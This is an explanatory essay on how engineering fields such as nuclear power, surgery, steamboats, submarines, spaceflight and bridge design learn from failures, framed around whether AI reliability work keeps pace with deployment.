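# How engineering fields learn from each other's failures, and why AI reliability work lags behind deployment

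## What does it take for a field to learn from a failure?

Engineering fields have often become more reliable by studying their failures. After a crash, fire or collapse, investigators look for the causes, and people who build or run similar machines may change how they work. Some lessons spread through a whole industry, while others stay confined to the plant where the accident happened or are forgotten once the people who remember it retire. The matter has become pressing again because companies have widely deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems while engineers and regulators still disagree about how dependable those systems are.

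Several fields with separate histories work on making computer systems dependable. Software engineers design, write, test and maintain programs. Machine learning researchers build programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Roboticists connect software to machines that sense and move in the physical world. System safety engineers look for hazards in the interactions between machines, software, people and organisations. Their discipline grew out of American missile and aircraft programmes after the Second World War.

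### Reliable parts and safe systems

A failure occurs when something does not do what it was meant to do. An accident is an event that causes injury or damage, and a near miss is one that could have become an accident but did not. Safety researchers often call both "incidents", as Drupsteen-Sint (2014) does in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, a doctoral thesis based mainly on Dutch companies. Following earlier research, she holds that accidents and near misses have the same causes, and that only the defences in place determine which one results. Near misses are also more common, so an organisation that studies them can learn without waiting for someone to get hurt. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident, such as petrol vapour in a closed room, even if nobody strikes a match.

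Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, over repeated use and under ordinary variation in conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the whole system in its setting. A lift that often fails to start is unreliable but may still be safe.

The reverse case, a reliable part in an unsafe system, occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A pressure-relief valve stuck open, and the water level in the reactor fell until it exposed the core. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, explains that the indicators showed the position of the switch that controlled the valve, not the position of the valve itself. The operators could not tell from them that the valve was open, even though the indicators were working correctly, so a more reliable indicator of the same design would not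 have helped. The operators had also been trained to avoid putting too much water into the reactor.

### Five steps from failure to lasting change

Vicarious learning means changing one's own practice because of someone else's failure. For a whole field to learn this way, someone has to report the failure, and investigators have to work out why it happened and record the cause where outsiders can find it. People elsewhere then have to recognise that it bears on their own work and make a lasting change.

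Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the early steps had gone fairly well. Similar incidents had occurred at other plants, the same equipment had caused trouble before, and critics had faulted the operators' training. Carroll reports that none of this had changed practice at the plant or across the industry. The utility's president later said that the inadequate "experience feedback loop" had helped make the plant vulnerable.

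Drupsteen-Sint also divides learning into five phases, made up of 13 steps. But she built her model for learning within a single organisation, and the two sequences only partly match.

| Learning across a field | Nearest part of the model in Drupsteen-Sint |
|---|---|
| Someone reports the failure | Acquiring information |
| Investigators find the causes | Investigation and analysis |
| They record the result where outsiders can find it | No separate phase; sharing and storing information supports every phase |
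| Others recognise it as relevant to their work | No separate phase; incidents from other organisations can enter as information at the start |
| They make a change that lasts | Planning interventions, intervening, evaluating |

Three of her five phases fall within the last step of the field's chain. People have to choose remedies, carry them out and check that they worked, and each task can go wrong separately.

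In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) used an earlier version of the model, with 11 steps in four stages, to find out where the process stalls. They surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete responses from seven sectors. About 98% of respondents said their organisation had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 53% said it had one for evaluating the remedies. Asked to name the main bottleneck, 20% chose evaluation and 19% chose reporting. According to respondents' comments, evaluation was a bottleneck because, where it took place, it often established only that someone had carried out the remedy, not whether the remedy prevented a recurrence.

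The researchers also estimated how much "learning potential" remains after each stage by multiplying the shares of respondents who thought each stage went well. With 65% for investigation and 60% for planning, about 39% remains after two stages (0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39). This probably exaggerates the loss, because multiplying the shares treats the stages as independent, and an organisation that investigates well is likely to plan well too. The survey results are consistent with such a link, since a single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the answers about performance. However, the same pattern would appear if contented respondents simply gave high marks throughout. The 39% figure is best read as a rough illustration of how losses accumulate.

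To find the reasons behind the bottlenecks, Drupsteen and Hasle (2014), in *Why do organizations not learn from incidents?*, held focus groups in seven organisations. Participants cited a lack of time, fear of blame or extra work, gaps in competence and a weak sense of urgency. Some employees did not know what to report, because managers wanted both more reports and a lower incident rate. Others believed that every incident was unique, which removes the reason to study any of them. Safety researchers use the term "distancing through differencing" for a similar habit between organisations, in which one group dismisses another's accident by pointing to differences in its own situation. Nobody in the focus groups mentioned evaluation, the step that safety professionals had most often picked as the main bottleneck. It seems more likely that few of them had seen anyone do it than that it gave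 them no trouble. All of this evidence comes from what people said about their own workplaces. The companies that took part also wanted to improve, so the ordinary company may do worse.

Carroll also found a disconnect between investigators and managers in his research on American nuclear plants. The investigating teams wanted to explore causes in depth, while managers wanted recommendations they could act on. Managers often waited for a draft report instead of working with the team, and then sometimes weakened the recommendations or rejected them because of cost.

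He contrasts this with the inquiry into a heater fire at a chemical plant. Operators had changed the firing pattern so that the hottest spots were away from the instruments meant to detect danger, and a new cleaning method had left coke inside the tubes, which nobody had checked. The team looked beyond the heater and asked why staff had altered the process without knowing the consequences. The plant then introduced a procedure for examining the wider effects of any local change. Theorists of organisational learning call fixing only the immediate fault single-loop learning, and changing the practices that led to it double-loop learning. Double-loop learning can prevent accidents that look nothing like the first one.

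A written record also leaves out more than its readers may realize. In the nuclear industry, according to Carroll, nearly every new piece of shared information comes with the name of a person to contact, because much of the knowledge is local and unwritten. To adopt another plant's practice, engineers call the plant, visit it or invite its staff over.

### The checklist, from cockpit to operating theatre

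On 30 October 1935, a prototype of the Boeing bomber that became the B-17, the Model 299, crashed just after take-off at Wright Field in Ohio, killing two of the men aboard. The crew had not released a lock that held the control surfaces still while the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft had no mechanical defect, and the pilot was among the Army's most experienced. The remedy was a short checklist for each stage of a flight, designed on the assumption that experts forget things. Its use spread through military and then civil aviation.

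Surgeons took up the idea some seventy years later. They saw that in surgery, as in aviation, a trained team works through a complicated routine in which a single omitted step can kill. By then aviation could also offer lessons in teamwork. *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) recalls the analysis of a series of air accidents in the 1970s, after which airlines began to train crews to share information and to challenge a captain's mistake. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist of 2008 combined the list with this kind of teamwork. Its 19 items include plain checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics in the hour before the incision. They also require everyone in the room to give their name and role and to talk through what might go wrong. Teams go through the checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves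 the room.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, for up to 30 days in hospital. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Teams carried out all of six selected safety measures in 56.7% of operations, up from 34.2%.

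The hospitals received a lot of help along with the sheet of paper. At each one, a local investigator led the project with the administration's support. The researchers told these local leaders where their hospitals were falling short, sent a training video, held a teleconference with each team and visited every site. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward.

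Results from single hospitals show how hard it is to tell which part of the programme helped. At one lower-income site, correctly timed antibiotics went from 29.8% of eligible cases to 96.2%, and complications dropped from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly through fewer infections. Better antibiotic timing could easily explain that drop. At a high-income site, teams had already performed all six measures in 94.1% of operations and hardly changed, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication may account for this, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how faithfully teams held the new briefings. Without a control group, the study also could not rule out causes unrelated to the checklist. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit the influence of background trends, and they called for further work on how the checklist worked and how long its effect would last.

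Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide checklist programmes. The Canadian province of Ontario soon required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, which let researchers study adoption on a large scale. David Urbach and colleagues' *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance.

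For deaths, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This is consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth, which would be worthwhile for a cheap measure, but it is hard to reconcile with a drop close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals. Part of the difference may come from the starting point. In the high-income hospitals of the earlier study, deaths had fallen only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that chance could explain.

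Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study that many teams had probably not used the checklist in earnest, whatever their hospitals reported. This is plausible. *Surgical checklists* calls evaluations of the tool overwhelmingly positive but also reports that its use in practice sometimes falls short. However, the same argument could explain away any bad result unless someone measures how well teams use the checklist separately from the outcome. Researchers have since developed a rating scale for this purpose, described in *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization*, which observers use to score how teams behave as they go through the list.

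The two studies show that a compliance figure is poor evidence of learning. Ontario's hospitals found another field's lesson, recognised its relevance and adopted the tool, but patients' outcomes gave no clear sign that practice had changed. The studies do not settle whether the first overstated the benefit or Ontario's hospitals copied the form without the habits that made it work.

### Three ways to lag

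People who say AI reliability lags may be making any of three comparisons, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

An AI system's measured reliability can lag behind its capability, meaning what it can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report capability as a success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Two systems can both average 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks but differ in reliability. One may solve the same 80 tasks on every attempt, so its users can learn what to trust it with. The other may have an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so its chance of solving a given task three times in a row is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

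Deployment means putting a system to use outside the laboratory, where its failures have real consequences. Reliability effort lags behind deployment when the money, staff, testing time and research devoted to reliability do not keep pace with releases. Poor reliability alone does not prove neglect, because a company may spend heavily on a hard problem and still sell an unreliable product.

The number of people whom a failure could hurt may grow faster than safeguards such as human review, limits on use, fallback procedures, incident reporting and law. A developer can truthfully report that its system became more reliable in a year when the system harmed more people than ever. For example, if the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises fivefold.

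## When did visible disasters lead to more reliable technology?

American steamboats became safer per passenger-mile in the first half of the nineteenth century, but annual deaths from boiler explosions rose because river traffic grew faster than safety improved. The explosions were visible disasters, meaning failures whose harm is large, public and plainly traceable to a technology. Yet 36 years passed between the first deadly explosion and a law that clearly reduced such explosions. The US Navy, by contrast, began a lasting reform less than two months after it lost a submarine in 1963.

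### Steam boilers

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because boilers might explode. Soon after the partners' patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed high-pressure engines. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1992) used this history to warn software engineers. IEEE PSES, a society of product-safety engineers, reprinted her paper in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

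She points out that boiler technology lagged behind engine technology. Engineers quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder and how strong an engine's materials had to be. They knew far less about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion weakens it or why it bursts. The new engines put more strain on boilers than the materials and workmanship of the time could bear.

Builders added two safety devices to steam boilers. A safety valve let steam out when the pressure became dangerous, and a lead plug was supposed to melt if the boiler grew too hot. But explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, this was because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler and had assumed that careful, capable people would run it. Many operators had little training, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding the devices. Critics mostly blamed the owners and operators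 for the explosions and rarely faulted the designers.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a steamboat hazard that came from the design of the whole boat. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept up steam during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. A boiler in that state could probably burst at a pressure its safety valve allowed. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why.

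The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat was on the *Washington* in June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, but the state legislature ignored the advice. A British parliamentary committee called for frequent inspections around the same time, also without result. In 1824 an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, but a bill in Congress about high-pressure boilers failed. Another explosion killed about 60 people on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis in February 1830. Congress still passed no safety law, but it ordered the Treasury to investigate.

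The Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that injecting cold water into a hot boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to the theory that the water flashed into high-pressure steam. A slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one.

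The experiments also showed that the plugs were unreliable partly because steam pressure could force some of the metals out of their alloy, changing the mixture. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure.

The Institute delivered its reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837. Outside the Institute's own journal, they appeared in only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of them. The investigation had succeeded, but the people who ran boilers had no easily found account of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts.

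After the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, the House agreed to a safety bill that the Senate had already passed. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while the passenger and survivor figures in *Invention & Technology* imply more than 180. The resulting Steamboat Act of 1838 required inspections every six months but set no criteria for them. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, his only income from the work, and inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

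The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,562 people by the end of 1848. Many politicians still trusted owners to keep their boats safe out of self-interest. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said he had never been in an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

Congress passed a stronger act on 30 August 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That total may include deaths from other causes, since the data in Langlois and colleagues imply only 238 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The new law created a federal inspection service with government-paid staff. Each year inspectors had to test every boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level,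 which finds weak metal without releasing a cloud of steam. The law also capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a locked safety valve and an adequate water supply, and authorized inspectors to license engineers.

The new steamboat law exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853). *Action against the New Steamboat Law*, in the same magazine, reported a petition by captains, pilots and engineers, who said that boats had not had time to comply. The magazine thought that they really wanted repeal.

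In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke described an unregulated system that failed until federal law replaced it. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the system was failing. They combined records of explosions with estimates of travel on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Multiplying their yearly rates by the distance travelled gives the totals below. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

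| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths a year | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 92 | 24.6 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 111 | 9.2 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 72 | 2.8 |

The figures support part of each account. Travel had become much safer per mile before the 1852 act, as Langlois and colleagues argue. But the public saw more deaths a year, and that number fell only after the act. Some of the earlier improvement came from machinery. By about 1850, boats were adopting clearer water gauges, stronger boiler ends, and a separate pump that fed the boilers even at the dock.

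To isolate the effect of the laws, the economists fitted a trend to the yearly rates, allowing for the age of the fleet and for crowding. They found no effect from the 1838 act and a clear drop after the 1852 act. They estimate that if the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, compared with the actual rate of 0.0022. By 1860 the estimated rate had fallen to 0.0037, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022, so the 1852 act may mainly have hastened an improvement that was already under way.

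A second test, of whether one equation could describe the years before and after the 1852 act, also suggested a break. The draft contains an arithmetic error, but the corrected statistic, about 3.9, still exceeds the threshold of 2.71. The finding that the 1838 act had no effect is less certain. It depends heavily on the trend line, because the explosion rate more than halved between 1838 and 1839 and mostly stayed near the lower level. The years before 1852 were also subject to government influence, through the 1838 act and the federally funded research.

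The 1852 act did not cover locomotives or boilers on land. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson attributes Britain's low figure to the high standards the country had enforced since the later nineteenth century. The United States had only about twice as many people, so population explains little of the gap. A fair comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country.

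That same year a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. According to the trade magazine Design World, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers then drew up boiler rules that became state law in 1908, and published its first general boiler code in 1914. Some companies objected that government had no business interfering. Factories got a comparable code 62 years after Congress adopted an effective remedy for passenger steamboats.

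### SUBSAFE and its rule on evidence

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was responsible for the Navy's submarine safety requirements in 2003, described the most likely sequence to Congress that year (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). A pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray caused short circuits, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by using compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture had probably frozen in the air pipes and blocked the flow.

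The Navy had a warning from the submarine's last overhaul, when a shipyard used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of about 3,000 brazed joints, as many as it could without delaying the vessel. Of those, 14% were below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints would have been below standard.

The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive. In June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, and that December it issued the criteria for certifying each vessel. The program is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and making sure that it can surface if water gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

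Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which includes signed records of welds, materials, inspections and pressure tests. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the work does not count, however good it was or whoever did it. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, explains that the evidence may be a number or a description, but someone must be able to verify it by observation, measurement or test. A predicted probability of failure does not qualify. In support of this exclusion, she writes that in every software-related accident she had studied, decision makers had relied on a risk calculation to conclude that the accident could not happen. The Navy's rule helps more with questions about the past, such as whether a shipyard tested a particular weld, than with how a new design will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

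The programme also divides authority among three offices. One sets the technical requirements, another manages construction and repair, and the third audits safety. Any of them can halt certification until the others resolve its objection.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Accounts differ on whether to count this as a SUBSAFE loss. The programme was nearly five years old by then, but the Navy certifies submarines one by one, and Sullivan testified that the *Scorpion* had no certification. Leveson found that the Navy had still lost no certified submarine as of 2017.

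Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of the *Scorpion*, but that claim is weaker because investigators never established with certainty why the submarine sank. The case also shows that certification took years to reach the whole fleet. The improvement is large, but the programme probably does not account for all of it. The earlier average goes back to the primitive submarines of the First World War, so better engineering would have lowered the loss rate anyway.

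SUBSAFE nearly faded too. In the mid-1980s, audits found defects, and senior reviewers concluded that past success had led to complacency and that staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* the following January made the review more urgent. The Navy later included *Challenger* in its yearly training, a clear example of vicarious learning.

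### From *Challenger* to *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets, where rubber rings were supposed to form a seal. Engineers had found erosion on a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. As more flights returned safely with eroded rings, NASA and the company that made the boosters came to accept limited damage. On the eve of the launch, the company's engineers warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged the warning, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers.

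In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. She argued that the managers, whom many observers had blamed for knowingly gambling to keep to a schedule, had mostly followed the agency's procedures, and that each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before. On her account, replacing a few managers would not have solved the problem.

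NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years, redesigned the joint and created a new safety office. The redesigned joint never caused another accident. But on 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing. The original requirements did not permit debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them.

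The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It drew parallels with *Challenger* and criticised safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme they were meant to check. It also cited the Navy's SUBSAFE programme as an example of independent technical authority. NASA had already begun to study SUBSAFE. Sullivan reports that the agency and the Navy started exchanging safety practices in August 2002, and that 40 Navy staff spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center in January 2003.

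NASA had repaired the joint but kept much of the practice that had let engineers and managers grow used to a fault. In organisational learning terms, this was closer to single-loop than to double-loop learning. The accident record alone cannot show whether the shuttle became safer, because the difference between one loss in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88 could easily be chance. The evidence that NASA failed to learn is that people handled the falling foam in much the same way as they had handled the eroded rings.

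### Large bridges and the 30-year pattern

After a collapse, bridge engineers have usually fixed the type of bridge that fell, then run into the same problem with another type. Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker described this pattern in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), their study of 143 accidents, which the forensic engineer Sean Brady has summarised. They identified a series of prominent failures, each in a well-established type of bridge.

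| Year | Bridge | Type | Main cause | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girder with wrought-iron ties | Beams twisted and buckled sideways | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Design made too little allowance for wind | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Parts under compression buckled | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind set the deck in motion | 33 |
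| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Plates with small flaws and welding stresses buckled | 30 |

Sibly and Walker thought that designers had extended a successful form until a factor that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in large ones, without breaking the accepted rules. The approval of the Dee Bridge shows how success can weaken scrutiny. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian writing in American Scientist (2004), cites evidence that the inspector disliked this kind of girder but passed the bridge because so many similar ones appeared to work.

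Engineers relearned an old lesson from the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since 1818, so designers in the 1850s, including John Roebling, stiffened their decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Wind had already set other slender bridges in motion before the collapse. Engineers rebuilt the Tacoma Narrows bridge with stiffening trusses.

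Petroski explains the interval as roughly the length of a professional generation. In his account, engineers who remember why a rule exists retire, and their successors apply it without knowing its limits. Sibly and Walker had also suggested a communication gap between generations, but they offered the timing as a point for discussion and said it might be coincidence.

The caution is justified. The pattern rests on four intervals, of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Intervals between unrelated accidents would normally vary far more, but the researchers chose these five accidents from a much larger set, and a different definition of a major failure would have produced different dates.

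The forecast for about 2000 is a fairer test of the idea because Petroski made it in advance. In 1993 he named the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, as the type most likely to fail. Spans were growing, and cables had begun to vibrate unexpectedly. Engineers fitted dampers, and no completed bridge of this type suffered a catastrophic failure. Instead, two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000, swayed so much that their operators closed them. Designers had not allowed for the sideways push of people walking. As the decks moved, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance, which increased the motion. The London bridge reopened in February 2002 after engineers added dampers.

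In a 2006 article for the American steel-construction institute AISC, Petroski suggested that the London closure could count as the expected failure. The footbridges fit his account of the cause, since a minor force became important in a more slender design. They fit the forecast poorly, because he had predicted a different type of bridge and neither footbridge collapsed. He also leaves out the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, on the grounds that undersized connecting plates caused it rather than a new kind of behaviour. That exclusion follows from his theory, but the theory is hard to disprove if it can count a bridge that only swayed and exclude one that collapsed. He expects another test around 2030. The individual cases strongly support the account of forgotten assumptions, but they don't establish a 30-year interval between failures.

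### Repairs before the year 2000

Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so many programs would have treated 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, companies and governments searched their systems for such dates, repaired or replaced the software, and tested it with clocks set forward. Widely quoted but rough estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, though some of the money bought new systems that organisations would have needed anyway.

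No disaster prompted most of the work to fix the year 2000 computer bug, although some systems failed early, such as shop terminals that rejected credit cards expiring in 2000. Serious faults were rare when the date arrived. In one case, a British hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Critics concluded that much of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that countries and small organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. On this view, repairing many minor systems after they failed might have been cheaper. The software engineer Martyn Thomas defended the work in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), pointing to the serious faults that engineers had found and corrected beforehand.

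Quiggin's comparison is good evidence against treating every system as urgent. It is weaker evidence that the whole programme was unnecessary, because countries that started late often relied less on computers and could use products that suppliers had already corrected. Thomas's evidence shows that some repairs prevented real failures, but not that the total cost was justified. Settling that question would have required leaving a fair sample of important systems unrepaired, and few organisations would have agreed to take part.

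### Five conditions compared

Five conditions help explain why some of these cases led to reform sooner than others: visible victims, a known cause, an available remedy, someone able to enforce it, and someone who bears the losses from failure.

| Case | Visible victims | Known cause | Available remedy | Enforcer | Someone who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1816–1837 | Yes | Disputed until 1836 | In part | None at federal level | Seldom the owners |
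| Steamboats, 1838–1851 | Yes | Yes, but few boatmen knew it | Yes | Weak inspectors | Owners, mostly on paper |
| Steamboats from 1852 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Federal inspectors | Still seldom the owners |
| *Thresher* | Yes | Probable | Yes | Separate Navy offices that could halt certification | The Navy |
| *Challenger* | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the joint | Safety staff who depended on the programme | NASA, through lost flights |
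| Large bridges | Usually | Yes, after each failure | Yes, for that type | Inquiries and design rules | Owners and sometimes engineers |
| Year-2000 repairs | Very few | Yes, in advance | Yes | Regulators, auditors and customers | Organisations whose systems would stop |

Victims alone did little to speed up reform. Steamboat passengers died in large numbers for decades, while the year-2000 repairs went ahead with hardly any victims because the cause was known precisely, the deadline was fixed and organisations expected to suffer the consequences of their own failures. Reform was also possible without certainty about the cause. The Navy never proved why the *Thresher* sank, but it could identify several weaknesses that might have sunk it and deal with them all.

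An enforcer appears to have mattered more. The 1852 act gave inspectors a public salary, a definite test and the power to order changes, all of which they had lacked under the 1838 act, and explosions then fell sharply. The act introduced other safety measures too, so the decline cannot be attributed to inspectors alone. The *Challenger* reforms, which left safety staff without real independence, also suggest that enforcers matter.

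The history of steamboats gives less support to liability as a remedy. The 1838 act presumed the owner negligent after an explosion. The 1852 act dropped that presumption at the owners' urging, yet explosions became rarer. But few victims had ever sued, so this is weak evidence about the effect of liability that owners fear, or of the insurers and courts that now attach a financial cost to failure.

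The five conditions do more to explain how a reform starts than how it lasts. Bridge designers once knew why wind damaged bridges and had a proven remedy, but they forgot both over decades of success. The Navy tries to prevent such forgetting with repeated audits and yearly training in which staff hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Even so, Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that staff cuts made him doubt whether the Navy could keep providing adequate technical support and oversight for submarine construction and maintenance.

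## What do statistical studies show about learning from failure?

Most statistical studies of learning from failure find that organisations do better after they have failed, but a common way of analysing the data can produce that result even when nobody has learned anything. The studies count failures across many organisations and use regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They can include failures that were too obscure for anyone to write a case history about.

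### Failure and success in rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, asked whether organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn more from failures or from successes. Rockets suit the question because launches fail often enough to count and the failures are hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the researchers covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426, or about 9%, failed. They used logistic regression, which handles yes-or-no outcomes, to relate the chance of failure to each organisation's past record. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail than those with none.

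They also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held from year to year, organisations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months. The 34% may not mean much, though, because University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success in the first place. They said such learning might occur in other settings.

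The size of a failure and an organisation's previous experience both influenced how well the organisation learned from the failure. Organisations learned poorly from small failures and near misses. The researchers cite NASA's mild response when foam struck the shuttle *Atlantis* the year before the loss of *Columbia*.

### Other companies' accidents

After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them. Haunschild and Sullivan cite this case in *Learning from Complexity* (2002) to show that airlines differ in how well they learn, even under strict regulation. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997.

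The study compared each airline's yearly rate of accidents and incidents with its record over the previous three years, giving older events less weight. Airlines with more past events had lower rates afterwards, but the effect was small. Each additional recent event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, when the average was about four.

The variety of causes seemed to matter more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured their diversity with the formula −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each category's share of the causes. An airline whose events all have the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores ln 4, or about 1.39. One version of the score combined and weighted three years of events, and airlines one standard deviation higher on that version had 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures.

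An airline executive gave an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn. One of his company's pilots had taken off with ice still on the wings, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on two engines. The accidents looked unrelated, but when the airline examined them together, it found that pressure to leave on time had contributed to both. This is close to double-loop learning, because the airline questioned its own priorities as well as the mistakes.

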